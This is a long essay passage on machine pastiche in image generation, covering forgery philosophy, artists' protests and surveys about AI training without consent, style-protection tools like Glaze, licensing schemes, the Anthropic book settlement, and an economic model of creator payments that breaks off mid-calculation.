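*The New Value of the Archive*, an article on image generation and style, suggests that a prompt resembles a search more than an instruction. The user retrieves an image from a region of possible images, much as a picture editor searches a stock photography library. An editor who picks a photograph of a rainy window means something by the choice, although she did not arrange the raindrops. Jon Rafman made art by searching Google Street View, so searching is compatible with serious intention. But a user who searches may intend the choice and presentation of an image without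 intending its details.

This matters more in pastiche than in many other kinds of picture, because the imitated artist's decisions are often in the details. Mureșan's irony depended on what his pioneers were doing. A user who knew his work would have rejected the drummers or asked for something nastier, but other users might have accepted them.

### What a perfect forgery lacks

Philosophers have asked a sharper version of this question about forgery. In 1937 the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren passed off his own *Supper at Emmaus* as a Vermeer. A leading expert declared it a masterpiece, and a Rotterdam museum acquired it. Van Meegeren confessed in 1945, when he faced a collaboration charge for selling another "Vermeer" to Hermann Göring.

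The philosopher Alfred Lessing argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that Van Meegeren's confession could not have made the painting any less beautiful, because nothing on the canvas had changed. He found the fault in the painting's place in the history of art. Vermeer's way of painting was an achievement when he worked it out in the seventeenth century. Van Meegeren could learn it from Vermeer, and by signing Vermeer's name he claimed an originality that his own work lacked.

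Nelson Goodman, another American philosopher, was less willing to separate beauty from history. In *Languages of Art* (1968) he imagined Rembrandt's *Lucretia* beside a copy so good that he could not tell them apart by looking. He argued that knowing which was which still made an aesthetic difference, because it told him that there might be a difference to see and that he should train himself to see it. As evidence, he cited Van Meegeren's fake Vermeers. While experts accepted the fakes as genuine, each new one resembled some painting already counted as a Vermeer. Once the experts had grouped the fakes separately, even amateurs could spot them.

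Goodman also distinguished painting, where only the object Rembrandt worked on is the *Lucretia*, from literature, where any accurate copy of a poem is the poem. A fake novel has no canvas to examine, and it is fake only because of who wrote it and when.

Both arguments change when the imitation is open. When everyone knows that a Ghibli portrait is machine-made, nobody is claiming Miyazaki's achievement for it, so Lessing's charge against van Meegeren doesn't apply. One could still argue that a work's value depends partly on how it came about, even if nobody can ever see a difference, just as a widow might refuse an identical replacement for her wedding ring. But this alone doesn't favour human work, because the history of a machine pastiche would matter too, and some of those histories, such as that of Es Devlin's national portrait, are interesting.

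The argument needs an account of which parts of the history confer value. In *Unlimited Editions*, Leitch and Chen (2025) propose that artistic value comes from the concerns that drive people to make images. For their opening illustration, they asked Bing's image generator for Renoir's people at lunch in the style of Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages. Renoir had painted his friends at a riverside restaurant, including the woman he later married. The generator can reproduce the lunch but not his reason for painting it. However, a user could have her own reason for making such an image, so a machine pastiche can have value on this account too.

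### What the arguments predict about viewers

These writers were mostly not making forecasts, but their arguments lead to different expectations about what people will see and prefer.

| Argument | When viewers do not know the maker | When they do know |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | People who know the artist well rate pastiches below the artist's best work, whoever made them | Human and machine pastiche fare equally badly |
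| Benjamin's aura | Little difference on a screen, where the original is a reproduction too | Viewers standing before the original value it more as they learn its history |
| Jameson's blank parody | Viewers enjoy the style and can name it, but cannot say what the artist used it for | The same |
| Baudrillard's simulacrum | After seeing many imitations, viewers care less about the original | Labels make little difference |
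| Steyerl's mean image | Pictures from default models look alike, and those from specialised models less so | The same |
| Missing intention | Pictures reward close attention to detail less | The gap narrows if the user can explain the choices |
| Lessing on forgery | No difference in judged beauty | Beauty holds steady, but viewers give less credit for achievement |
| Goodman on forgery | Viewers fail at first and improve with practice | Knowing that there is a difference helps them find it |

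The popularity of machine pastiche is consistent with Jameson's view, since he expected an enormous appetite for images of this kind. Lessing's view is also compatible with a blind test in which people preferred the machine's version. On his view, a writer who made that choice and then lost confidence in their own taste would be drawing the wrong lesson, because they had judged beauty and may have judged it well. The same result would be a problem for Goodman only if practice did not help people tell the two versions apart.

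Reactions to labels are harder to interpret. If viewers mark a picture down on learning that a machine made it, they may be reacting to its history, as Lessing would allow, or they may just dislike machines. Researchers could begin to separate the two explanations by giving viewers different histories for the same picture, for instance that a user typed one line, or that a user spent a month rejecting results that missed the artist's irony. Only viewers who care about how a work was made should rate the two versions differently.

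## The case for refusing AI trained without consent

A person can find a machine pastiche beautiful and still object to how it was made. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish digital painter, makes dreamy scenes of wizards, dragons and castles, and game companies have hired him to illustrate *Dungeons & Dragons*, *Magic: The Gathering* and *Horizon Forbidden West*. In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. Within about a month, users had included Rutkowski's name in about 93,000 prompts recorded by Lexica, a website that tracks them, according to *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022). Michelangelo, Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci had each appeared in about 2,000 prompts or fewer. A later BBC article, *AI*, put Rutkowski's total above 400,000.

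His own diligence had made his style easier for the model to imitate. He had posted many large, clear pictures on ArtStation, a portfolio site where game and film studios look for artists. He had also written English descriptions of them, which help blind visitors and search engines. The model learned from these descriptions which words went with his pictures.

At first Rutkowski thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name to see whether a client had published one of his pictures, and found images under his name that he hadn't made. According to Creative Bloq's *It's terrifying*, some users even signed his name to their images, which turns a pastiche into something close to a forgery. He told the BBC that even he would struggle to tell the imitations from his own work.

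"I've lost part of my career," Rutkowski told Stew (2023) in *Artificial intelligence*, a report for ITV News. The interviews support only part of this claim. Rutkowski spends 20 to 40 hours on an illustration, and a generator can mimic one in seconds. But most people who typed his name into a free program would never have commissioned a painting, and he was still working for *Dungeons & Dragons*, whose art directors, he said, "appreciate a human hand". His best evidence is of harm to his name. Clients find freelance illustrators by searching for them, and a search for Rutkowski now led to pictures that strangers had generated.

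Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Glaze* that when a model cannot imitate an artist well from a name alone, an imitator can fine-tune it on as few as 20 pictures, in under 20 minutes on a cheap home graphics card. The researchers, at the University of Chicago, worked with professional artists, including Karla Ortiz. They cite the American illustrator Hollie Mengert, whose style a Reddit user copied this way before giving the model away. Most independent artists live on commissions, which they win by posting samples online, and those samples are enough for an imitator to fine-tune a model.

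Defenders of the models can reply that pupils have always learned from other people's pictures without asking, and that some later took their teachers' customers. Refusers usually answer that AI imitates faster and at a greater scale, since a follower of Caravaggio needed years and painted by hand. That answer is incomplete, because photography was also fast and cheap, and it ruined many portrait painters without owing them a fee. But a camera didn't need the painters' portraits in order to work. Learning from pictures and competing with other artists are both ordinary. Refusers object most to a company copying an artist's works to build a product that competes with her.

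They also had no real chance to refuse. Carolyn Henderson manages the career of her husband, the painter Steve Henderson. She emailed Stability AI to ask it to take his work out of its data, and nobody answered.

### The ArtStation protest

In early December 2022, AI-generated images began to appear on ArtStation's front page. Users responded by posting a stop sign with the words "No To A.I. Images". Within a week they had uploaded it thousands of times and filled the site's trending page, according to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*. When moderators removed the signs, the protesters posted more, some with the line "Round Two, You're Not Listening".

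The artists who shared the sign did not all want the same remedy. In 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images*, Jon Neimeister, who led the 2D art on the game *Smite*, did not want AI images on ArtStation, "at least not without a proper tagging and filtering system". He feared that art directors would stop looking for people to hire there. The concept artist Jessie Lam thought labels were not enough and wanted a ban. Game World Observer reported that Dan Eder, a character artist on the game *MultiVersus*, told his followers he didn't hate AI art and thought it fine for mood boards and references, but objected to people putting generated pictures in their portfolios as their own work. Another user, julianb, called AI art fascinating but said its use of artists' work without consent was unacceptable, and wanted ArtStation to keep it off the site.

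Some of these complaints have nothing to do with training data. A portfolio site full of generated pictures is less useful to employers even if the generator was trained only on paintings whose owners had consented.

ArtStation, which then belonged to Epic Games, responded to complaints about AI training by offering artists a "NoAI" tag. Tagging a picture added a line to the page's code telling AI systems not to use it, and the site's terms now forbade companies to train image generators on tagged work. ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) explained that the tag was off by default because the company did not want to be "a gatekeeper with site terms that stifle AI research". Leaving a picture untagged neither allowed nor forbade its use, and copyright law would decide whether the use was legal.

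PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art* reported that critics thought this sentence put AI creation on an equal footing with human creation. The default also mattered in practice, because companies were collecting pictures while the law was unsettled, so an artist who said nothing was in effect letting them go ahead. Making refusal the default was feasible. The rival site DeviantArt had introduced a similar flag in November, and its *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets* described the flag as "selected by default". Neither tag guaranteed that pictures would not be collected. PC Gamer's *ArtStation will allow artists to opt out of AI programs* noted that ArtStation had not made clear whether its tag would block anything or simply rely on developers to obey it.

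### What the surveys can support

Protesters are a self-selected group, and so are many of the people who answer surveys about AI. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Three quarters of them lived mainly from their art. Almost all (99%) disliked generative AI, 92% of them strongly, and 85% never used it in their work. About 80% felt that they competed with it. While 54% reported that it had lowered their income and most of the rest saw no change, 90% thought it had reduced their opportunities to earn.

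In the written comments, an art director wrote, "They fired me." A costume designer was planning a doctorate outside art because her employer was replacing her work with ChatGPT. By contrast, an illustrator and printmaker said AI images had brought in more customers who cared about handmade things.

The first author, Harry Jiang, is a professional illustrator. He recruited 35 respondents by handing out flyers at an artists' convention and asking artists he trusted to pass the survey on. The other 343 came through his contacts on Bluesky, Discord, Instagram and similar sites, and had to show a portfolio or other proof that they were professionals. The respondents are working artists, but they belong to overlapping online circles where people share opinions. The researchers warn that a survey openly about AI's effects on work probably drew people with strong and negative views, and they do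 not claim to speak for all visual artists. The 99% is therefore a poor estimate for the whole profession. The income figure is weaker still, because each respondent had to judge what had caused any fall in earnings.

Adobe, which sells Photoshop and the image generator Firefly, reached a very different result in June 2026. Its survey, *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), sorted nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the United States, Britain and Japan into four groups.

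| Adobe's name for the group | Share of sample | Use AI daily | Attitude to AI in creative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Champions | 25% | 47% | 85% excited |
| Pragmatic Middle | 41% | 25% | 51% mostly open, 27% excited |
| Enthusiastic Converts | 24% | 32% | 58% excited |
| Deliberate Skeptics | 10% | 4% | 50% sceptical, 39% against |

In the Pragmatic Middle, 86% thought AI had been good for their work overall. Yet 92% believed companies should not train AI on artists' work without consent, close to the 97% of sceptics who did.

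Adobe's sample is also skewed. The company excluded anyone who was not at all familiar with AI, and it does not explain how it found its respondents. It describes the undecided as "still reachable", as a seller might describe potential customers. The 92% figure fits Adobe's commercial interests, because the company has promoted Firefly as the generator that respects artists' rights, and a demand for consent would threaten its rivals more.

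The two surveys reached different people, and a different mix of jobs can't account for the gap between their results. Illustrators were among the most cautious respondents to Adobe's survey, yet 42% of them were excited about AI and only 25% were sceptical or opposed. Neither survey can show what share of artists refuse AI, and neither measured earnings, which would take a random sample and financial records.

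Only Adobe reported figures on consent to training. Jiang and colleagues quote one artist who stopped using the image generators Midjourney and NightCafe after learning that their makers took art without permission, but they don't count how many others feel the same. Adobe's sample mostly likes AI, so its figures show that opposition to training without consent extends well beyond the people who refuse to use the technology. The opposition is milder in some professions than the 92% suggests. Only 48% of illustrators and 32% of video professionals strongly agreed that training needs consent.

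Musicians have similar worries. PRS for Music, which collects royalties for British songwriters and composers, surveyed more than 2,630 of its members. According to *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Harteam Moore, 2026), 79% were worried about competition from AI music, up five points since 2023, and 93% thought creators deserved payment if AI-generated content drew on their music. PRS would probably collect some of those payments, so it too has a stake in the answer.

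For many artists, refusal depends on whether artists were asked and paid, though others would refuse on any terms. Shan and colleagues surveyed about 1,200 people in the art world, most of them professionals, and were surprised to find most participants as troubled by the taking of existing work without permission or pay as by AI art itself. One participant would have "no problem" with a generator whose makers had asked the artists and paid them.

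### Proving that a person made it

Machine pastiche also harms artists who have never used a generator and whom nobody has imitated. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues about the strain of having to prove that "you are a real person now". Another artist, who had seen people falsely accused of using AI, now records how she makes most of her pieces as evidence. Fear of such accusations is reasonable, because an illustrator in the same survey said that being caught with AI art is "a death sentence" in any serious field and that art directors blacklist the offender at once.

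Writers face the same suspicion. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes authors who lost book deals, places on prize lists and jobs after readers decided that a machine had written their work. The accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other non-white authors, and on newcomers who have not yet developed a recognisable style. Detection software is unreliable. Early detectors were biased against people writing in a second language, and OpenAI withdrew its own because it was so often wrong.

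Some painters try to make the human hand visible. In *My brushstrokes against AI-art*, Revoy considers leaving his brushstrokes unsmoothed as a "human signature", although he finds it hard not to tidy them. A generator can imitate loose brushwork, so visible strokes can declare human authorship but are weak proof of it. A recognisable style protects artists from suspicion only until a model learns to reproduce it. After that, as Rutkowski found, the style itself makes people unsure who painted what.

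If every developer got consent and paid for every picture used in training, viewers would still wonder whether a person had made the picture in front of them. That gives artists a reason to oppose generated pictures even if the training is fair.

### Ways of refusing

The simplest way to refuse is not to use the tools, but bosses and clients can make this difficult. About a third of the artists whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed had bosses or clients who encouraged AI, a third had ones who discouraged it, and the rest heard neither or got mixed messages. Freelancers had more freedom to refuse than employees, and one comics artist had built up a clientele partly by promising not to use AI. One employee recalled a boss who said that people "who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai". Even artists who refuse to generate images sometimes have to work from generated ones that clients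 send them. Others have stopped updating Photoshop, or given up Adobe's software, to avoid its AI features or keep clients' work from being used for training.

Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States. Eight never used generative AI, six rarely did and one sometimes did. Use did not always match opinion, since one artist who strongly disliked the technology used it occasionally and another who was neutral never did. The researchers describe this refusal as collective resistance that takes continuing effort, more than as private choices. These artists saw making art as a way to build a community and remember its past, and they thought the development and use of generative AI worked against such ties, for instance by helping companies exploit workers.

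The paper opens with one of the last works of Keith Haring, an American artist who died of AIDS. He deliberately left most of the canvas blank to represent lives the disease had cut short. In late 2023 someone used AI to fill in the rest and posted the result, which angered many people. It may have been a competent pastiche, but it destroyed the point of the picture. The objection had little to do with lost income, and no licence fee would have answered it.

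Artists can also withhold their work, which Taylor and colleagues call a data strike. They mention fan fiction writers who took their stories off public sites. Others tried to spoil the training data by publishing explicit stories. Illustrators have more to lose from a strike. Of the artists in the Glaze survey who posted work online, 53% expected to reduce or remove it, if they had not already, and 55% of that group thought doing so would significantly damage their careers.

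Artists can avoid part of this problem by moving to another site. Cara, a portfolio site that appeals to artists opposed to AI, grew from 100,000 to 700,000 users in five days when artists left Instagram over its owner's AI plans, according to *ArtStation Has New Owners* (Plunkett, 2026). 404 Media reported that Patreon, where fans pay creators directly, now blocks known AI training crawlers across its site while allowing those that help people find creators through search.

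Organisers can also refuse AI work. The art show at Comic-Con, the American comics convention, allowed some AI work under its rules until artists complained. Within a day, the organisers banned anything that AI had made "either partially or wholly", according to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*. Some artists have sued, including Ortiz and the cartoonist Sarah Andersen in *Andersen v. Stability AI*.

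ArtStation changed its position in September 2026, shortly after Epic sold it to KitBash, a company that runs 3D art platforms. The new owners turned on the NoAI tag for all new uploads and existing portfolios, as 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reported. They also began working with the internet company Cloudflare to block known AI crawlers but not ordinary search engines. Artists who want to permit training can turn the tag off.

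This gave the protesters of 2022 the default they had wanted, nearly four years late. Plunkett found that professional artists' reactions mostly fell between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late", because companies had been free to copy the site's pictures in the meantime. The site's owners conceded that no measure makes public artwork impossible to scrape. They did not ban AI images, and they admitted that their filters had failed to stop such images crowding out other work. Foley (2026) reported in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* that some artists thought a ban would be the easier solution.

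Glaze, the tool that Shan and colleagues built, lets artists keep posting their pictures and tries to make them useless to an imitator. An image generator learns from a list of numbers that a component called a feature extractor produces from each picture. These numbers represent, among other things, the picture's style. Glaze chooses a different style and looks for the smallest changes to the picture that will move its numbers towards that style. People see almost no difference, but a model that trains on the altered pictures attaches the wrong style to the artist's name, and later requests for her style produce something recognisably different.

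In tests by the Chicago laboratory that developed Glaze, 93% of the artists surveyed rated its protection successful. That fell to 87% when an artist had altered only a quarter of her online work, which matters because most artists had posted a great deal before Glaze existed. The laboratory later released Nightshade, a more aggressive tool that aims to damage the model itself by teaching it wrong meanings for ordinary words. Both tools have proved to give limited protection.

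### Refusing "AI" as a whole

Luccioni and LaCroix accept many of the complaints against the industry but think campaigns against "AI" are poorly targeted. The word covers image generators, chatbots, climate models, data centres and imagined future machines, and a fair complaint about one may be untrue of another. They argue that attacking all of these as a single menace repeats the companies' own portrayal of AI as one powerful force with a will of its own. That portrayal makes the products look more impressive than they are and hides the decisions of particular firms, such as which images to copy. They think laws against such a vague target would fail, and that it would be better to name the system at fault and enforce existing law, including copyright.

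They are sympathetic to artists, who hear from employers that they must use AI and from peers that using it will ruin them. But their account of artists shows how easily the meaning of "AI" shifts. To support a claim of massive rejection by the artistic community, they report that 99% of artists polled disliked "AI" and that 85% refused to use it at all. The figures match those of Jiang and colleagues, who asked about generative AI, measured its use at work, and warned against treating their sample as the whole community.

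Refusers can reasonably reply that most of them are more specific than the slogan. The artists whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed mainly meant systems that respond to typed prompts, such as Midjourney and ChatGPT. A 3D artist in the Jiang survey used AI to transcribe meetings, and Eder was content with mood boards. Refusers can also point out that companies did much of the work of grouping different kinds of AI together, by building generators into software that artists already owned and by telling staff to embrace AI in general. An artist who wants to accept some features and reject others has to decide again with every update. Jiang and colleagues add that researchers who try to design better AI tools for artists tend not to ask whether artists want them.

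Blanket refusal also has a tactical advantage. A boycott works better when many people join it, which they can do only if the rule is easy to remember. Comic-Con's organisers could act within a day partly because the demand was simple.

The simple rule is also unfair in places. Read literally, it bars a hand-painted picture with one generated patch of sky, and a work made with a model trained only on the artist's own drawings. It also makes every false accusation more serious. A rule against models trained without consent would match the refusers' main grievance much better, but the organisers of an art show cannot check what a model was trained on, and often the exhibitor can't either. Until they can, a total ban is the only version of the rule that organisers can apply without relying on developers' claims.

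## The case for licensing with consent and payment

Licensing addresses the refusers' main complaint, that companies copied artists' work without asking and kept the proceeds. Its supporters don't object to imitation itself, and they consider a machine pastiche made with the artist's agreement, for a fee she accepts, no worse than a poster of her painting. Holly Herndon invited strangers to sing in her voice, and Es Devlin let a model draw anyone in the country in her charcoal style, each on terms she chose.

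A scheme can provide either consent or payment without the other. An artist may agree to lend pictures for a university experiment without being paid, while a tax on AI companies could pay her without anyone asking her permission. Since 1909, American law has let anyone record their own version of a song already released on record without the songwriter's consent, provided they pay a royalty at a rate set by law.

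A licence also has to cover something the artist controls. Copyright generally doesn't protect style, so she cannot charge for her style alone. She can charge a developer who wants to copy her pictures for training or use her name in advertising, and she can write limits on imitation into the same contract. A developer who already has the pictures and believes the law allows copying them has much less reason to sign.

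### What artists ask for

Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024), in *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, surveyed 459 artists between March and September 2023. They found about half through social media, flyers, email lists and personal contacts, and the rest through a commercial survey panel. The clearest result was that about 80% agreed developers should have to disclose in detail which art they train on, while only 8% disagreed. Licensing depends on such disclosure, because an artist can't charge for or refuse a use she doesn't know about.

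The researchers asked artists to imagine that somebody else had used a model to make work recognisably in their style. 41% agreed that the result should belong to them, 39% that it should belong to the person who used the model, and 27% that it should belong to the company behind the model. Respondents could agree with more than one option. Artists who had used AI image tools themselves were less likely to say the imitation should belong to them and more likely to say it should belong to the user. American law may not recognise any of these claims, since courts have refused copyright in pictures that a machine made on its own.

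Many artists who don't need payment still object to giving for-profit companies a free licence. Lovato and colleagues report that half of respondents did not need compensation, but the most common answer overall, at 23%, was that the artist didn't need to profit and didn't want for-profit companies to profit either. Another 6% wanted nobody to profit. Only 18% would donate their work for training, and 5% said only that they didn't need to profit.

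About 37% wanted money, but they disagreed about the form. A flat fee was the choice of 12%, while 11% chose a share of the model maker's profits, 7% a share of what users earn from the results, and 7% a share of any profit at all. Just over 1% chose a tax, and 9% were not comfortable with any of the options. Respondents could tick as many options as they liked, but they ticked only 465 in total, so nearly everyone chose only one.

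The survey had no question about whether a developer should need permission. It was open to anyone over 18 who identified as an artist or worked in an arts-related field, so it may have included people with another income, who can more easily forgo a fee. It also dates from 2023, when image generators were less widely used in commercial work than they are now.

Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerlein (2025), in *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, reanalysed the answers of 252 practising US artists from the same survey. They found 137 different combinations of views across five topics, including ownership and payment. Only 18 artists (7%) shared the most common combination. They thought AI was both a threat and a good development, wanted disclosure, claimed ownership of imitations, and would still donate their work. No single standard contract would suit a group this varied, which is an argument for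 letting artists choose among several.

Other groups have been firmer about permission. In December 2024 the British government proposed letting developers train on copyright works unless the owner opted out. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) reports that 88% of the roughly 10,000 people and organisations that replied through the consultation's website wanted developers to license works in every case, and 3% supported the government's plan. Most people who answer a government consultation on copyright have copyrights to defend, so the 88% shows how united they were but little about artists in general. The figure is also compatible with Lovato's results, because a licence can be free.

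### What stock libraries pay

Stock libraries were the first businesses in the visual arts to license images for AI on a large scale. Photographers and illustrators upload pictures, customers pay to use them, and the library passes on a share of the money. The library already has the contributor contracts and labelled images that a developer needs.

Shutterstock set up its Contributor Fund in 2022, after it began licensing its library to AI developers, including OpenAI. The fund pays contributors part of the income from those deals, based on how many of their pictures went into the data, and contributors can opt out of future deals. Adobe trained the first version of Firefly on its Adobe Stock library and on openly licensed and out-of-copyright images. It pays Adobe Stock contributors a bonus based on how many pictures they have supplied and how often customers have licensed them. Getty Images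 launched its own generator in 2023, trained on its library, and each year divides a share of the income among contributors, based partly on their number of files and partly on their ordinary sales.

The companies have disclosed more about how they calculate payments than about how much artists receive. Bloomberg reported that Shutterstock earned about $104 million from licensing to AI developers in 2023, and that Adobe was offering contributors about $3 a minute for new video to train on. Figures for what a typical illustrator has received are scarce, so nobody outside the companies can easily judge whether the payments replace lost sales. *AI Licensing* (2025), a list of deals kept by the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for copyright owners, presents them as proof of a growing market. The list shows that developers will sign licences, but not that the people who made the pictures earn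 much from them.

Consent is incomplete even for Adobe's Firefly. Many Adobe Stock contributors learned only after Firefly's launch that Adobe had trained it on their pictures. They had accepted general terms, which Adobe read as covering AI, and they could not keep their work out of training without leaving the library. Bloomberg also found that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated. Contributors had uploaded these to Adobe Stock, and some came from Midjourney, whose makers had not licensed its training data.

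None of the three formulas measures how much an artist is imitated. A photographer with 10,000 pictures of office meetings will earn more than an illustrator with 50 drawings in an unmistakable style, even if users constantly ask for the illustrator's style. That may be fair for stock photography, where customers want a particular subject and rarely care who photographed it. But it gives little to someone like Greg Rutkowski, whose name was the attraction. In 2024 the estate of the landscape photographer Ansel Adams complained publicly that Adobe Stock was selling AI-generated pictures labelled as in his style. Adobe removed them. The estate had no share in those sales, although his name was used to sell the pictures.

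### What Anthropic paid for

The largest payment from an AI company to creators so far came from a legal settlement, not a licence. On 20 July 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between authors and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, concerned books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror.

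In June 2025 William Alsup, an earlier judge in the case, ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) points out that the permission to train still stands. Anthropic could have bought one copy of each novel, trained on it and owed the novelist nothing more, so the settlement money is for the piracy.

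The settlement's terms are just as narrow. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that represented the authors, explains in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that the settlement covers only past acts and gives Anthropic no permission for future training. Authors keep any claims they may have over what Claude writes, so an author who finds Claude imitating her can still sue, though a claim over style may not succeed. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the payment as compensation for using pirated books to train Claude, but according to Lieff Cabraser, Anthropic certified that it had used neither collection of pirated books in any commercial model.

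*Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals, reports that authors and publishers claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books. The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that each claimed book should bring in about $3,127 after lawyers' fees and other costs. Where a publishing contract is still in force, the publisher takes half by default, leaving the author about $1,564. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 listed titles, could expect about $21 million.

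The amount a writer receives depends on whether her book was in a pirate collection and whether somebody had registered its copyright, not on how distinctive her writing is or how often people ask Claude to write like her. One author complained that three of her books earned nothing because her publisher had failed to register them, and that the publisher would take half the payment on the two it did register. By early September, two outside groups of lawyers and one class member had appealed. The class member objected, among other things, to the exclusion of unregistered books.

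Still, the settlement supports the case for licensing by showing that a company can find and pay the owners of nearly half a million works under pressure from a court. Claims covered 91% of eligible books. The settlement also makes piracy an expensive way to gather training data, but a developer can now avoid that expense by buying books without negotiating with their authors.

### Licensing everyone at once

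A developer can negotiate a licence with Getty, but hardly with every illustrator who has posted a drawing. The usual proposal for reaching the others is collective licensing, in which an organisation represents many artists, sells one licence for all their work, and divides the income among them. PRS for Music does this for British songwriters when a radio station plays their songs. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, recommend the same approach for AI, because a single generated output may draw on the work of a great many authors, artists and composers. Their paper was published by the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences.

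Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, has examined the idea several times, most recently in a 2026 article on its feasibility in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In her 2025 keynote, *Generative AI*, she considered it as a possible compromise and looked for lessons in the disputes over photocopying and home taping. At an earlier event, reported in RightsTech's *Copyright and AI* (2024), she said that Congress would have to create the system and that her greatest doubts were about whether it could work.

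Earlier collective licences covered uses of a work's expression, such as playing a song in a bar. Part of Samuelson's objection is that training doesn't exploit expression in that way. This objection is strong for most of what a model learns, such as the fact that shadows fall away from the light. It is weaker for machine pastiche, where the user wants one artist's expressive choices. But those choices are style, so the legal basis for a fee is weak even here.

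In *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, Stephens complains that Samuelson raised just about every conceivable objection to licensing in an earlier law review article. Stephens grants that access is a difficulty, because existing collecting societies cover published works while developers use every kind of content. A society for illustrators would begin with its own members, but most pictures on the internet belong to people who have never joined one.

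Dividing the money is harder still. The legal scholar Matthew Sag argues that licensing doesn't scale to the amount of data that training requires. He also expects that a body like ASCAP, which collects royalties for American songwriters, would fail because nobody can trace an output back to the works behind it. ASCAP, by contrast, can find out which songs a station played.

A fund can avoid tracing by paying a flat amount per work, but the payments would be very small. If Anthropic's entire $1.5 billion were divided equally among the 5.8 billion images in LAION-5B, the collection from which Stable Diffusion's makers drew their training data, owners would receive about 26 cents per image. An illustrator with 500 pictures in the collection would receive a single payment of roughly $130. Pastiche is the one case where payment by use looks practical, because many users type the artist's name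 and a company could count those requests, though the artist would receive nothing when users described the style without the name.

In Europe, proposals have moved towards payment without individual bargaining. In March 2026 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to encourage voluntary collective licences, make developers disclose their training data, and have courts presume infringement when they don't, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026). *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), from Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for open access to knowledge, goes further and proposes a collective payment mechanism, following a call for a European levy by Mistral, a French AI developer. It argues that individual deals link the largest developers to the largest rights holders and can never cover most training data.

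In the United States, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) argue in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* that artists with a distinctive style may find it nearly impossible to sell new work when machines can produce very cheap substitutes. They want a new "learnright" that would let creators charge for the use of their works in training. In *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need Learnright*, Malone and Pasquale argue that creators deserve compensation regardless of the current limits of copyright law.

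A levy would satisfy Malone and Pasquale's demand for payment, but it would not require artists' consent. An artist who would never have agreed to imitation would receive a small payment and still be imitated. Supporters can reply that artists are already imitated without being paid.

### How payment can cost artists their customers

The argument about cheap substitutes depends on payment making up for lost sales. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) accept that payment can do this, but show that it may also cause some of the losses. They use a mathematical model of a marketplace such as Shutterstock or Adobe Stock, with no data on real artists.

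The platform sells work by two creators and pictures from an AI trained on that work. Buyers' tastes are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with the weaker creator at one end and the stronger at the other. A creator's picture is worth her quality minus the distance between her style and the buyer's taste. An AI picture suits every buyer's taste exactly, so it is worth the AI's quality. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for AI pictures. Creators receive a fixed share of their own sales. A creator who can't cover her costs leaves, and the platform can no longer train on her work.

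In this example, the two creators have qualities of 0.6 and 0.8, the creators' share is one half, and costs are 0.05 times quality, or 0.03 for the weaker creator and 0.04 for the stronger. Prices and qualities are on the same scale, and the number of buyers is set to 1. Before AI arrives, buyers within 0.6 − *P* of the weaker creator and within 0.8 − *P* of the stronger one will pay a price *P*. The platform earns most when *P* × (1.4 − 2*P*) is highest, at *P* = 0.35. At that price, 25% of buyers choose the weaker creator, 45% choose the stronger, and 30% buy nothing.

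Now the platform adds an AI. Its quality is a base level, here 0, plus half the quality of each creator whose work it was trained on, so 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Every buyer values an AI picture at 0.7, and the platform charges that price whether or not it pays creators for training.

**Without payment for training**, the platform keeps the whole 0.7 from each AI sale but only half of *P* from each sale of a creator's work. It therefore wants to raise *P* and push buyers towards the AI. The weaker creator's departure stops it from going too far, because without her pictures the AI would be worse and harder to steer, and the platform's profit would fall below what it earned before AI. So it raises *P* until she only just covers her costs:

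½ × *P* × (0.6 − *P*) = 0.03

The higher solution is *P* = (0.6 + √0.12) / 2, or about 0.473. She keeps 0.6 − 0.473, or about 13% of buyers, and earns 0.03, which leaves her nothing after costs.

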